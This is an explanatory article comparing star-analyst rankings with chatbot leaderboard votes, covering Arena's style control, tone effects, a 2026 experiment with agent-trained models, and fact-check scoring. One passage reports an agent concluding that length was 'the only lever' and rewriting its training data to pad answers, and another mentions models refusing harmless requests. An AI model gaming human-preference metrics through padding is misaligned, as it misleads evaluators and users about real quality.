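Winning a title depended most on factors that mainly reflect how well known an analyst is. Performance mattered in some cases, but HKUST reports that recommendation accuracy had the smallest effect on selection for the All-America team. In the year after their election, All-America stars' recommendations and earnings forecasts did not differ significantly from those of other analysts. Emery and Li concluded that both rankings were largely popularity contests.

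The *Journal*'s stars did worse, with forecasts no better than other analysts' and recommendations that were significantly worse. Luck does not obviously explain this, because a single year's best stock pickers owe so much to luck that they should fall back towards the average the next year, but not below it. The result may be particular to those years. *Star sell-side analysts listed by Institutional Investor, The Wall Street Journal* (Kucheev, Ruiz and Sorensson, 2015) found that the *Journal*'s stars were the most profitable of those on four star rankings in later data.

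The *Journal*'s entry rules allowed recognition to affect even its list. An analyst had to cover at least five qualifying shares in an industry, normally including two of its ten largest. HKUST reports that only 1,370 of more than 4,000 analysts were eligible in 2001. Small brokers tend to follow small companies, which made many of their analysts ineligible however good their picks were.

European polls look similar. Gresse and Porteu de La Morandière (2016), in *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings*, studied 15 years of rankings by Institutional Investor and Extel and found that the size of an analyst's employer mattered most. Analysts needed a talent for good recommendations to become stars, but that talent did not affect whether they were re-elected or reached the top. An earlier thesis by Porteu de la Morandière (2012), *Les classements des analystes financiers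 européens sont-ils informatifs pour les investisseurs ?*, found almost no relation between analysts' ranks and their measured performance, including their performance the following year.

But a large employer may improve an analyst's forecasts as well as bring fame. The University of Illinois' *Star status among financial analysts overrated, new study says* describes research by Louis Chan and colleagues, who found that analysts at larger brokers forecast better. Chan says this is because they have more help with the numbers and chief executives take their calls. A fund manager who votes for an analyst at a big bank may be responding to the bank's name, to better research, or to both. The same problem arose with the layout of chatbot answers, which can help readers or merely impress them.

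Fang and Yasuda interpret similar evidence much more favourably. In their data, fund managers were more likely to elect analysts who worked for prestigious brokers, had more experience, covered more companies and updated their forecasts more often. They were less likely to elect analysts with large forecast errors. Fang and Yasuda treat these traits as signs of quality. Together, the traits explained only about a quarter of the variation in who became a star, so much of the vote depended on things neither side measured. Judging whether stars were better analysts therefore requires evidence of how their work performed.

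### Evidence that stars do better

Stickel (1992), in *Reputation and Performance among Security Analysts*, found that All-America analysts forecast earnings more accurately than other analysts and updated their forecasts more often. Stickel compared forecasts for the same company issued on the same date, so the stars could not look more accurate by waiting for more news. Share prices rose more after a star sharply raised a forecast than after another analyst did, but they responded almost the same to sharp cuts by either group.

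A 2007 study by Leone and Wu, which Fang and Yasuda summarise, examined how share prices reacted to analysts' recommendations from 1991 to 2000. Analysts who were later voted stars already did better than others before their election, and they continued to do better afterwards. Leone and Wu concluded that the stars had more ability and had not just been lucky.

Short-term price reactions are ambiguous evidence of an analyst's skill. If investors buy a share only because a famous analyst recommended it, the price will rise even if the analyst knows nothing new. Fang and Yasuda therefore calculated what an investor would have earned by following 392,711 recommendations issued between October 1993 and December 2009. The investor would have put $1 into each new recommendation and closed the position after 30 days. They analyzed buys and sells separately, counted "hold" ratings as sells, and left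 out repeated recommendations. Their main results also exclude technology shares, because the boom and crash around 2000 could have distorted them.

They then calculated each portfolio's alpha, adjusting for the market and for the returns that usually come with small companies, cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. They did this for an investor who trades at the close on the day before the recommendation comes out, and for one who trades at the close on the day itself.

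| Monthly alpha | Unranked analysts | All stars | First- and second-placed stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, traded the day before | 2.23% | 2.81% | 2.91% |
| Buys, traded a day later | 1.09% | 1.25% | 1.42% |
| Sells, traded the day before | −2.87% | −3.43% | −3.46% |
| Sells, traded a day later | −0.71% | −0.83% | −0.70% |

For sells, a more negative number means better advice, because the shares did worse after the analyst warned against them. With early access, stars beat unranked analysts by nearly 0.6 percentage points a month on both buys and sells, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. For investors who trade a day later, the stars' overall lead on buys shrinks to 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance. Only first- and second-placed stars keep a lead, and only on buys, where it is 0.33 points.

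Even that 0.33-point lead is weak evidence. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that a result would meet about one time in ten if there were no real difference. In one of the four risk models that Fang and Yasuda tried, the lead fell to 0.28 points and was not significant even at that level.

The table also shows that hearing a recommendation early is worth more than hearing it from a star. A client who learns of an unranked analyst's buy recommendation a day early earns 2.23% a month, while an outsider who follows only the top stars earns 1.42%. The big funds that vote in the poll get early updates, so they gain much more from star analysts than a private investor who reads the list in a magazine.

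The early figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a typical client earns. Fang and Yasuda did not observe when each client heard the news, and a fund that gets a call an hour before publication has already missed part of the price move. Other news on the same day could also have moved the price. When Fang and Yasuda removed recommendations issued close to a company's quarterly results, the stars' lead grew slightly, to about 0.64 points. Quarterly results therefore don't explain the lead, but other news, such as a merger announcement or a lawsuit, still could.

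Trading costs widened the stars' lead, because stars tend to recommend the shares of larger companies, which are cheaper to trade. Fang and Yasuda estimated that buying and then selling the shares cost about 1.1% for stars' buy recommendations and 1.7% for other analysts'.

### Why the studies disagree

Emery and Li scored recommendations by how reliably they beat an index of the analyst's industry. Fang and Yasuda report that the score was a t-statistic, which divides an analyst's average daily lead over the index by the uncertainty in that average. Suppose analyst P's picks beat their industry by 0.10% a day, with typical daily swings of 2%, and analyst Q's picks beat theirs by 0.06%, with swings of 1%. Over 250 trading days, P's t-statistic is about 0.8 and Q's is about 0.95, so Q ranks higher even though P's clients earned more relative to the industry index.

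Fang and Yasuda object to this measure because it penalises analysts whose picks have volatile returns, even if those picks earn more on average. The objection is fair for a large fund, which holds so many shares that most of the swings cancel out, but weaker for someone who follows a single analyst. The t-statistic is also a better guide to whether an analyst's lead was more than luck, which matters to anyone trying to predict the next year.

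Comparing picks with an industry index also leaves out gains from judging a whole industry correctly. If an analyst recommends every airline just before all airline shares rise by 10%, the picks only match the airline index. Fang and Yasuda's method would count most of that gain because it compares the picks with the wider market.

The two studies also give analysts different weights. Fang and Yasuda pool the recommendations, so an analyst who makes twenty counts ten times as much as one who makes two. Stars were 8% of analysts in their data but made 12% of recommendations. If the busiest stars are also the best, the stars' pooled returns will be higher than an average that counts each star equally.

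How long investors hold the shares matters because the stars' lead appears quickly and then stops growing. Fang and Yasuda found no significant difference between stars and others over the following 11 months. A study that measured returns over a full year would therefore spread the 0.58-point lead across 12 months, leaving about 0.05 points a month, which would be very hard to detect. For the same reason, an investor who bought a star's picks in January and kept them would not gain an extra 0.58 points every month, or about 7% a year. To do that, the investor would have to keep moving into new recommendations and hear about each one early.

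The two studies report similar results for investors without early access, although their conclusions differ. Emery and Li found no significant advantage for All-America stars' recommendations, and Fang and Yasuda found none for these investors except a small and uncertain one among the top stars' buy recommendations. The studies disagree more about clients who hear the recommendations first.

Anyone can check an earnings forecast against reported profits, so analysts have a strong reason to get it right. A recommendation is harder to score, and an analyst may keep a favourable one to stay on good terms with a company's managers. Even an accurate forecast earns investors nothing if everyone else made the same one, because the share price already reflects it.

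The evidence is mixed on whether analysts who forecast earnings more accurately also make better recommendations. *Do Accurate Earnings Forecasts Facilitate Superior Investment Recommendations?* (2003) found that their recommendations were significantly more profitable. Fang and Yasuda cite another study that supports this finding, and a 2010 study by Hall and Tacon in which accurate forecasters did not later make more profitable recommendations.

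Most studies since Stickel's have found that stars forecast earnings more accurately, although Emery and Li did not. But the difference may be too small to matter to an investor. Chan and colleagues compared more than 13,000 analysts from 1984 to 2002 and found that the best forecasters beat the worst by less than 1 cent per share on average. If the gap is that small, voters cannot pick out analysts who are much more accurate than their rivals, even if they all try to.

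Stars may also forecast some companies much better than others. Aharoni, Shemesh and Zapatero (2019), in *Does Competition between Stars Increase Output?*, found that stars concentrate their effort on shares where they compete with other stars, and forecast those shares substantially more accurately. An average over everything a star covers would hide this difference.

### Skill, luck, influence and connections

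Star analysts' lead in returns could have several explanations. Voters may have recognised skill, or they may have elected analysts who had a lucky year and then did well because of the title itself. The title could help because investors follow a star's advice and push up the price, or because company executives give stars better access. Fang and Yasuda tried to tell these explanations apart.

Fang and Yasuda first looked at the 12 months before each election result came out. The eventual winners already had better buy recommendations than other analysts, by almost the same margin as after the election. Winning the title cannot explain the earlier lead, and a lead due to luck should not have continued after the vote. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if luck before the vote and influence after it produced leads of the same size.

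This comparison is most informative for first-time winners, because repeat winners already have any influence or access that a title brings. Judging from Fang and Yasuda's figures, roughly three-quarters of each year's stars had also held a title the year before. A shake-up in 2002 and 2003 provides some evidence on newcomers. New rules and a legal settlement over biased research led many experienced stars to leave the profession, and fund managers promoted new analysts to star status and demoted some existing stars. The promoted analysts performed strongly both before and after their promotion, while the demoted ones lagged in both periods. Since the voters replaced some familiar names with new ones, they were probably not voting on fame alone.

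Fang and Yasuda tested whether the stars' lead came from their influence on investors by checking whether prices later fell back. If investors bought a share only because a star liked it, the extra gain should be temporary. The stars' lead did not reverse over the rest of the year, so influence is unlikely to be the main explanation.

To test for connections, they used Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stopped companies from giving important information to selected analysts before telling everyone else. If stars had relied mainly on such tips, their lead should have shrunk, but it did not shrink significantly. The rule did not end private meetings, though, and an analyst who often talks to a company's managers can learn a lot without hearing a secret. Jung and colleagues cite evidence that star analysts meet managers more often than others do. The test is therefore stronger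 evidence against selective tips as the main source of the lead than against access in general.

Fang and Yasuda also checked whether the vote contained information that an outsider could not get from an analyst's record. They grouped analysts by how likely they were to win, based on experience, employer, past errors and similar traits. Among analysts with similarly high chances, the winners went on to make better buy recommendations. Fund managers seem to have noticed something that these traits don't capture. This is the study's strongest evidence that voting adds something to a measured ranking, but it applies only to buy recommendations.

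*A stochastic model of superstardom* instead counted how often the same analysts came first and compared these counts with the pattern that luck alone would produce. It rejected luck as the explanation. But an analyst could keep winning by providing good service, without any talent for picking shares. Repeated wins show that voters agree with each other from year to year, which could also happen in a popularity contest.

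Fang and Yasuda claim only that skill accounts for part of the stars' lead, and their tests support that. Their evidence suggests that votes are related to performance, but it doesn't show that the first-place analyst is better than the third-place one. With early access, the difference between the top two places and the lower ones was only 0.14 points a month for buys and was not significant.

### What winning does to an analyst's work

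Comparing all stars with all other analysts mixes the effect of winning with the reasons they won. The 2019 draft by Jung and colleagues separates the two by comparing analysts who narrowly won third place with those who narrowly missed it, using their forecasts for the same company in the same year. Analysts do not know their scores or the winning threshold before publication, so they cannot aim to finish just above it. In the year before the vote, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, optimism, boldness or how often they issued forecasts.

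Among analysts with close scores, differences between winners and losers appeared after the vote. The winners' earnings forecasts became about 17 cents per share more optimistic relative to the losers', and their average error was about 11 cents larger. The winners also issued about 1.4 more forecasts per company each year.

A more optimistic forecast can still be more accurate. If other analysts expect a company to earn 50 cents per share and a star forecasts 55 cents, the star is closer whenever the company earns more than 52.5 cents. The draft found that winners were less accurate, but this result was less robust than the one on optimism. It reports a significant loss of accuracy for two ranges of close scores, but not for the full sample or the narrowest range.

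The accuracy result no longer appears in the abstract of *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?*, a later draft of the study (Lü, Xuan and colleagues, 2021), or in that of the version published in *Management Science* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Both abstracts report that winners become more optimistic, move share prices more, get higher priority on companies' earnings calls and have better careers. The claim that winning makes analysts less accurate now has much weaker support than the claim that it makes them more optimistic, although leaving a result out of an abstract does not amount to withdrawing it.

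The size of the original estimate is another reason for caution. An 11-cent loss of accuracy from one title is more than ten times the gap that Chan and colleagues found between the best and worst forecasters. The studies may measure errors differently, and a few very large misses strongly affect the figures in the 2019 draft, where the typical forecast missed by 12 cents but the average miss was more than 50 cents.

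The findings on recommendations also changed between versions. The 2019 draft found only weak evidence that winners' recommendations became more positive, while the 2025 abstract lists this change as a main result. *Optimism Pattern of All-Star Analysts* (2016), which followed stars through their whole careers, found instead that they were less likely to issue optimistic recommendations after election, although their forecasts became more optimistic. After they lost the title, their forecasts and recommendations both became less optimistic. Because that study compares the same analysts at different stages of their careers, other changes over time could affect its result. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers avoids this problem.

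Stars may also lose accuracy by trusting their own judgement too much. Companies often publish forecasts of their own profits, known as guidance. Klement's *star analysts think they know better* describes a study in which star analysts relied less on guidance than other analysts, and were more likely to forecast below it when the guidance was good news. Analysts who relied less on guidance became less accurate.

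A narrow win also seems to help an analyst win again. In the 2019 draft, 56% of third-placed analysts finished in the top three the next year, compared with 37% of those who had just missed the top three. The two groups had similar forecasting records before the vote, so the gap is hard to explain by skill alone. The title may attract votes by making the analyst better known, or it may help the analyst give clients better access to executives. Jung and colleagues warn that their method was not designed to explain re-election, but the pattern fits Gresse and Porteu de La Morandière's description of a club.

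This is consistent with the finding that stars are better on average. Suppose an able analyst's forecasts usually miss by 8 cents and an ordinary analyst's by 10. If a star title adds 1 cent to the able analyst's errors, that analyst is still more accurate. The narrow comparison also provides little evidence about analysts who come first by a wide margin.

Evidence from China suggests that winning can improve an analyst's work. In *Stale Information in the Spotlight*, Chen and Lu (2020) studied the contest run by the magazine *New Fortune* between 2005 and 2014. Fund managers and research directors rank five analysts in each industry, and the magazine weights their votes by fund size. In large industries, the top five become stars and appear on the front page, while the analysts in sixth and seventh place are finalists and get much less publicity.

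When the magazine announced the winners, investors bought shares that those analysts had already recommended. Over the next two trading days, these shares rose 0.66 percentage points more than shares recommended by analysts who had narrowly missed the top five. The announcement contained no new information about the companies, and the extra gain disappeared within six weeks. Fang and Yasuda looked for this temporary influence in the United States and did not find it. Private investors are a much larger part of the Chinese market than of the American one, and restrictions on betting against shares made it harder for professionals to correct the price.

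The effects on analysts' work lasted longer. Chen and Lu compared analysts who narrowly became finalists with those who narrowly missed. In the following year, the finalists made more profitable recommendations, and their earnings forecasts were more accurate and less biased. Their employers also gave them larger teams and colleagues who forecast better, so some of the improvement probably came from this extra help.

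These results are compatible with the earlier finding that Chinese analysts' forecasts became more accurate when *New Fortune* suspended its contest, because the two studies covered different parts of the process. The suspension removed the pressure on all analysts to please voters, while Chen and Lu measured what happened to analysts after a good result had brought them more resources. A contest can make forecasts worse while analysts compete for votes and still improve the later work of those who do well in it.

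Chen and Lu found the improvement only for companies whose share issues the analyst's employer had not handled. Where the employer had a banking relationship with the company, the finalists' forecasts were no better than those of analysts who had just missed becoming finalists, despite the finalists' extra staff.

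## How length, formatting and tone affect votes, and the correction for them

Researchers judge analysts by later results. Arena has no such results, but it keeps the text of both answers with every vote, so it can estimate how much voters favour longer or more heavily formatted answers. Since 2024 it has used this estimate to adjust its ratings, which it calls style control.

### Adding style to the formula

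LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). The group wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience of them suggested. For every answer, LMSYS counted the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), headers, list items and pieces of bold text.

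For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens also differ by 0.33, because one is again twice as long as the other. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one standard deviation, a typical difference, counts as 1.

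The Bradley–Terry formula gains a new term, S, for the difference in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + S)/400))

S = 174 × (c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

D is still A's rating minus B's. Each z is the rescaled difference in one feature, and each c is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The number 174 converts the total into Arena's rating points. In the 2024 votes, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A typical advantage in length was therefore worth about 43 points, and typical advantages in all three kinds of formatting together were worth about 13.

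Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens, six list items, four bold phrases and two headers, and B's has half of each. All four differences are 0.33. If 0.33 is one standard deviation for every feature, S is 174 × 0.323, or about 56 points. If the two models have equal ratings, the style term raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 58%. A vote for A is then less surprising, so it raises A's rating by less than it would under the basic formula, while a vote for B raises B's rating by more.

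If A wins 60% of many such battles, the basic formula puts it 70 points ahead of B. Style control attributes 56 of those points to presentation, which leaves A with a lead of 14. A should then win about 52% of battles in which the two answers have the same length and formatting.

Arena estimates the ratings and the coefficients together. It can separate style from merit only because each model's answers vary in style. If A always wrote twice as much as its opponents, nobody could tell from the votes whether A won because of its length or its content. The estimated effect of length depends on whether A does better than usual when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's.

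### How the rankings moved

LMSYS published the old and new ranks side by side. Several models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1st → 1st | 1st → 1st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |

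The two small models fell a long way, while the Claude models rose. Length had the strongest influence on votes overall, but Claude 3 Opus seems to have been hurt more by its plain layout than by its brevity. It rose to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, and to 8th when LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone.

Style control began as an option that visitors could select. It became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study that used the same method to rate newly trained models. A model's lead in the ratings now implies a win rate only for battles in which the two answers do not differ in style. If the higher-rated model also tends to write more, visitors will choose it more often than its lead implies.

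The default does not apply to every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the basic formula for its Search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built a separate leaderboard and found a similar preference for longer answers. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Adjusting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. With all of Scale AI's adjustments, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved into first.

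In one case, the formatting in Scale AI's data was partly an accident of how the test ran. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when Scale AI called them through their programming interface, and Scale AI showed voters that text unchanged. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. The adjusted rank is probably more useful to a customer who displays o3's answers in another way, because that customer could get the same content with a better layout.

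### Emojis and tone

Style includes much more than length and formatting. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added two more factors, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, read each conversation and sorted the chatbot's tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In one very positive example, the user asked which actor had owned a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot called the question delightful and wrote several paragraphs about James Dean, with emojis throughout.

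Tone had a much smaller estimated effect than length, whose coefficient was 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for a positive one, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, at −0.004, but emojis may still affect votes. They were included in the text given to the model that classified tone, so the tone coefficients may reflect some of their effect.

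The simple win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were, so a strong model that tended to write cheerfully would make cheerfulness look more powerful than it is.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones in 54% of their battles. LMArena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. In such cases, tone is part of doing the task well.

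A bad tone is also hard to separate from a bad answer. LMArena's example of a negative tone is a reply to a puzzle in which Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters. The reply includes a complaint that the user didn't need to mention that Sally is a girl, and then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. A voter who rejected this reply might have disliked the complaint or noticed the mistake, but the formula would record a negative tone and a loss in either case.

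When LMArena adjusted for tone, emojis, length and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. LMArena planned to add this broader adjustment to every category. When Huang and colleagues followed Arena's method in October 2026, they used only the four original features, so the default adjustment still does not seem to include tone and emojis.

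### When the correction removes merit

LMSYS acknowledged the main weakness of style control when it introduced the method. The coefficients are based on observational votes, and length may be correlated with quality for reasons that the formula leaves out. LMSYS gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. If voters choose the answer because it is right, the formula still attributes part of the win to length.

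Refusals and unfinished answers have a similar effect. A model that declines a harmless request in a short reply will probably lose that battle because it didn't help, but the formula also counts the loss as evidence that voters dislike short answers. Enough of these losses would raise the length coefficient and lower the scores of all models that write long answers, even if voters had no preference for length itself.

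The same problem arises with analysts at large brokers. Subtracting everything associated with the employer's size from their votes would remove the advantage of a famous name, but also some of the credit for better research.

A single coefficient also averages over different kinds of requests. Someone who asks for a three-week travel plan probably wants a longer answer than someone who asks for the capital of Peru. If extra length wins votes on travel plans but loses them on simple factual questions, an average coefficient is too small for the first and has the wrong sign for the second. Arena's decision to treat its Search leaderboard separately shows that the effect of style varies with the task.

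The adjustment can also remove too little. A feature that the formula omits keeps its influence on the ratings, unless it tends to accompany one that the formula includes. Long answers tend to contain more lists, for example, so when LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists picked up some of the effect of length and rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The four coefficients estimated together may therefore be a fair measure of style as a whole but a poor guide to which features matter.

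Scale AI found that its voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, an influence that Arena's four features do not cover. Scale AI suspects that people read the delay as a sign of careful thought, though an answer may also take longer because the model has done more useful work on it. A count of headers and bold phrases would also miss confident wording and citations.

Liu (2026) tried to measure how much of the effect of style is really a difference in model strength. Liu used 11 features, such as word count, paragraphs and bullet points, to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from a dataset released by Arena, without using the meaning of the text. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, the prediction scored the winning answer higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage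 points of each other, this fell to 58.5%, but predicting from which models were competing gave only 53%.

In these close battles, the coefficient for word count was 76% smaller than in the full data, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important. Much of the apparent preference for long answers therefore seems to come from strong models writing more than weak ones. Arena's method already accounts for this by estimating each model's rating along with the effect of style. But neither method accounts for differences between individual answers. Even when two models are equally good on average, one may write a longer answer to a particular question because it knows more about the subject.

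Only an experiment could settle whether formatting itself affects votes. Researchers could take one answer, make a copy without headers or bold text, and show each version to half of the voters. Any difference in wins would be due to the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Wu and Aji came closer to such an experiment in *Style Over Substance*. They used a language model to write deliberately flawed answers, and asked crowd workers, experts and other language models to compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Because Wu and Aji chose the flaws, the strength of the competing models cannot explain the result. It is good evidence that presentation can outweigh correctness, but weaker evidence about length itself, because an answer that is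 too short may leave out something the reader needs.

Formatting is easier to test than length because an editor can remove bolding without removing information, whereas doubling an answer's length also changes its content. The added text could be padding, repetition or useful detail, and readers may respond differently to each.

### Ten new models and 795 votes

In autumn 2026, Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates style from ability better than most studies do. They gave ten AI agents the same unfinished language model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into a working chatbot. The agents chose their own training data and methods. People then compared the ten chatbots in anonymous battles on a site modelled on Arena, both online and at a conference in San Francisco. The battles also included NVIDIA's finished version of the model as a reference.

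The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues then gave the agents the votes on their models and three more days of training before running a second round. They estimated the style coefficients separately for each round.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
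|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The April 2025 figures come from the formula that also included tone and emojis. They appear to be the latest that Arena itself has published as numbers. Arena's coefficients hardly changed between the two dates, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes them as fairly stable in votes up to July 2025.

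The individual coefficients in RSI Arena vary between rounds, and bold text has a large effect in the first but none in the second. But the four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, compared with 0.32 on Arena in 2024. An answer with a typical advantage in all four features would beat an equally good one about two-thirds of the time in RSI Arena and 58% of the time on Arena. The comparison is rough, because a typical difference in length was probably larger among the ten models in RSI Arena than among Arena's.

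In the first round, style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten from 365 points to 208. The best one, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, trailed NVIDIA's version by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterward, at 1,095 points to 1,094. Huang and colleagues calculated these ratings from 795 votes, after removing careless votes and battles in which the models could search the web.

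The narrower gap depends on only two models. Style control lowered the Astra-trained model's score by 66 points and raised the score of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 91, though that model still ranked last. Its typical answer had only 473 characters, and about a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150.

Models with longer answers still tended to have higher ratings after the adjustment. The correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 without style control and 0.72 with it, where 1 would mean that length and rating put the models in the same order. This correlation is a poor test of whether style control removed the effect of length, because it considers only the order of the models and not the gaps between their ratings. Style control narrowed those gaps but moved no model by more than two places, so the correlation could hardly have changed.

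Ten models are also too few to measure such a correlation well. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The remaining correlation with length, 0.72, is probably real, but its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. That range is so wide that the fall from 0.78 to 0.72 is almost no evidence of a real change.

Ten models are also too few to show why the link remains. The style-controlled rating had the same correlation, 0.72, with each model's improvement on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and other abilities. The models that wrote more may have been better, or the adjustment may have been too weak. Researchers would need many more models, including some that write long but poor answers, to distinguish between these explanations.

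The second round is more informative because the same agents changed their models' style. The DeepSeek-trained model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. It gained 305 points on NVIDIA's version without style control and 172 with it, but closed only another 4% of the gap between them on the ability tests. Style control removed less than half of the gain. The rest may be real merit, because a reader learns little from a reply of a few words, and tests with fixed answer formats would not measure that improvement. It may also be a style effect that the formula did not capture.

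The Astra-trained model's answers got shorter instead, from 519 tokens to 305. With style control, the model stayed level with NVIDIA's version, but without it, the model fell from 21 points behind to 93 behind. In 65 extra battles between the two, voters preferred NVIDIA's version 39 times and the Astra-trained model 18 times. The style-controlled list therefore shows the two as about equally good, although voters who saw both answers chose NVIDIA's version about twice as often.

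Length did not explain every change. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points under style control, though its answers stayed about the same length. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of length, because the agents also changed their training data and methods, and the second round had different questions.

One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and rewrote its instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. A commercial laboratory that studies Arena votes has the same kind of evidence. Style control weakens the incentive to pad answers, but a laboratory could still gain by improving a feature that its formula leaves out.

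### Good presentation as part of a good answer

Arena defends voters' preference for style even though it removes the effect of style from its default ratings. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", it argues, because a chatbot has to communicate well. This argument is sound for anyone who reads answers as the model first gives them. A clear layout saves the reader time, and a model that provides one unprompted is more convenient than one that has to be asked.

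But presentation is much easier to change than knowledge. A user can ask for a shorter answer or a table in a few words, and a company can put the same request in its product's standing instructions. Neither can make a model know more law or write better code that way. The style-controlled list is therefore more useful to a company that will set the format itself, and the unadjusted list is more useful to someone who will use the model's default style.

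The rankings with and without style control are most useful when read together. If a model falls ten places under style control, its customers know that much of its success was associated with long or heavily formatted answers, and they can check whether the extra text helps them. LMArena's *arena rank* describes the public code behind the ratings, including the style adjustment, so outsiders can refit Arena's released votes with their own features.

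Style control does not check whether an answer is correct, so it would deduct the same number of points from a correct table as from a wrong one with the same layout. Arena says the deeper worry is stylish answers that hide errors, and it now treats fact-checking as the more direct remedy.

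## Whether votes track factual accuracy, and how accuracy can be added to the score

In July 2026 Arena began publishing scores that combine votes with automated fact-checks. It made them optional on the Text and Search leaderboards, where the default rankings still depended on votes alone. The fact-checks also make it possible to compare models' popularity with their factual accuracy.

### How Arena checks an answer

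Arena draws a random sample of battles, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps those that someone could check on the web. For example, it keeps a claim about the default setting of a function in a programming library, but drops opinions about whether the president is doing a good job and details about invented characters in a story.

AI search agents then look for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of claims with verified labels. For example, if only 80% of the claims that the agents rate at 90% are true, calibration lowers that estimate to about 80%. An answer's factual score is the average probability across its claims. The answer with the higher score wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

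| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims checked | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

If errors were spread evenly, an answer with five claims, each 87% likely to be true, would have a 50% chance of containing no error. Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, so more than half of five-claim answers may be free of them. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

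### Combining facts with votes

Fitting ratings to votes, as Arena usually does, amounts to minimising a loss, a number that grows when the ratings predict the results badly. The combined score has one loss for the votes and another for the factual outcomes, and a single set of ratings has to fit both:

Combined loss = (1 − w) × vote loss + w × factual loss

Here w is the factuality weight, which Arena sets at 25%. Arena also adds a small penalty for extreme ratings. A weight of zero would restore the ranking by votes, and a weight of 100% would ignore the votes.

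A factual outcome is a number between 0 and 1. If a and b are the average truth probabilities of the two answers, the first answer receives:

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

T controls how much a given gap in accuracy counts. Arena sets it so that the factual outcomes vary as much as the votes do. A vote counts as 1, 0 or, if undecided, 0.5. If 36% of votes are undecided, as in the 2023–24 records, a typical factual outcome must be about 0.9 or 0.1, where 0.5 is a tie. An ordinary gap therefore counts as nearly a full win.

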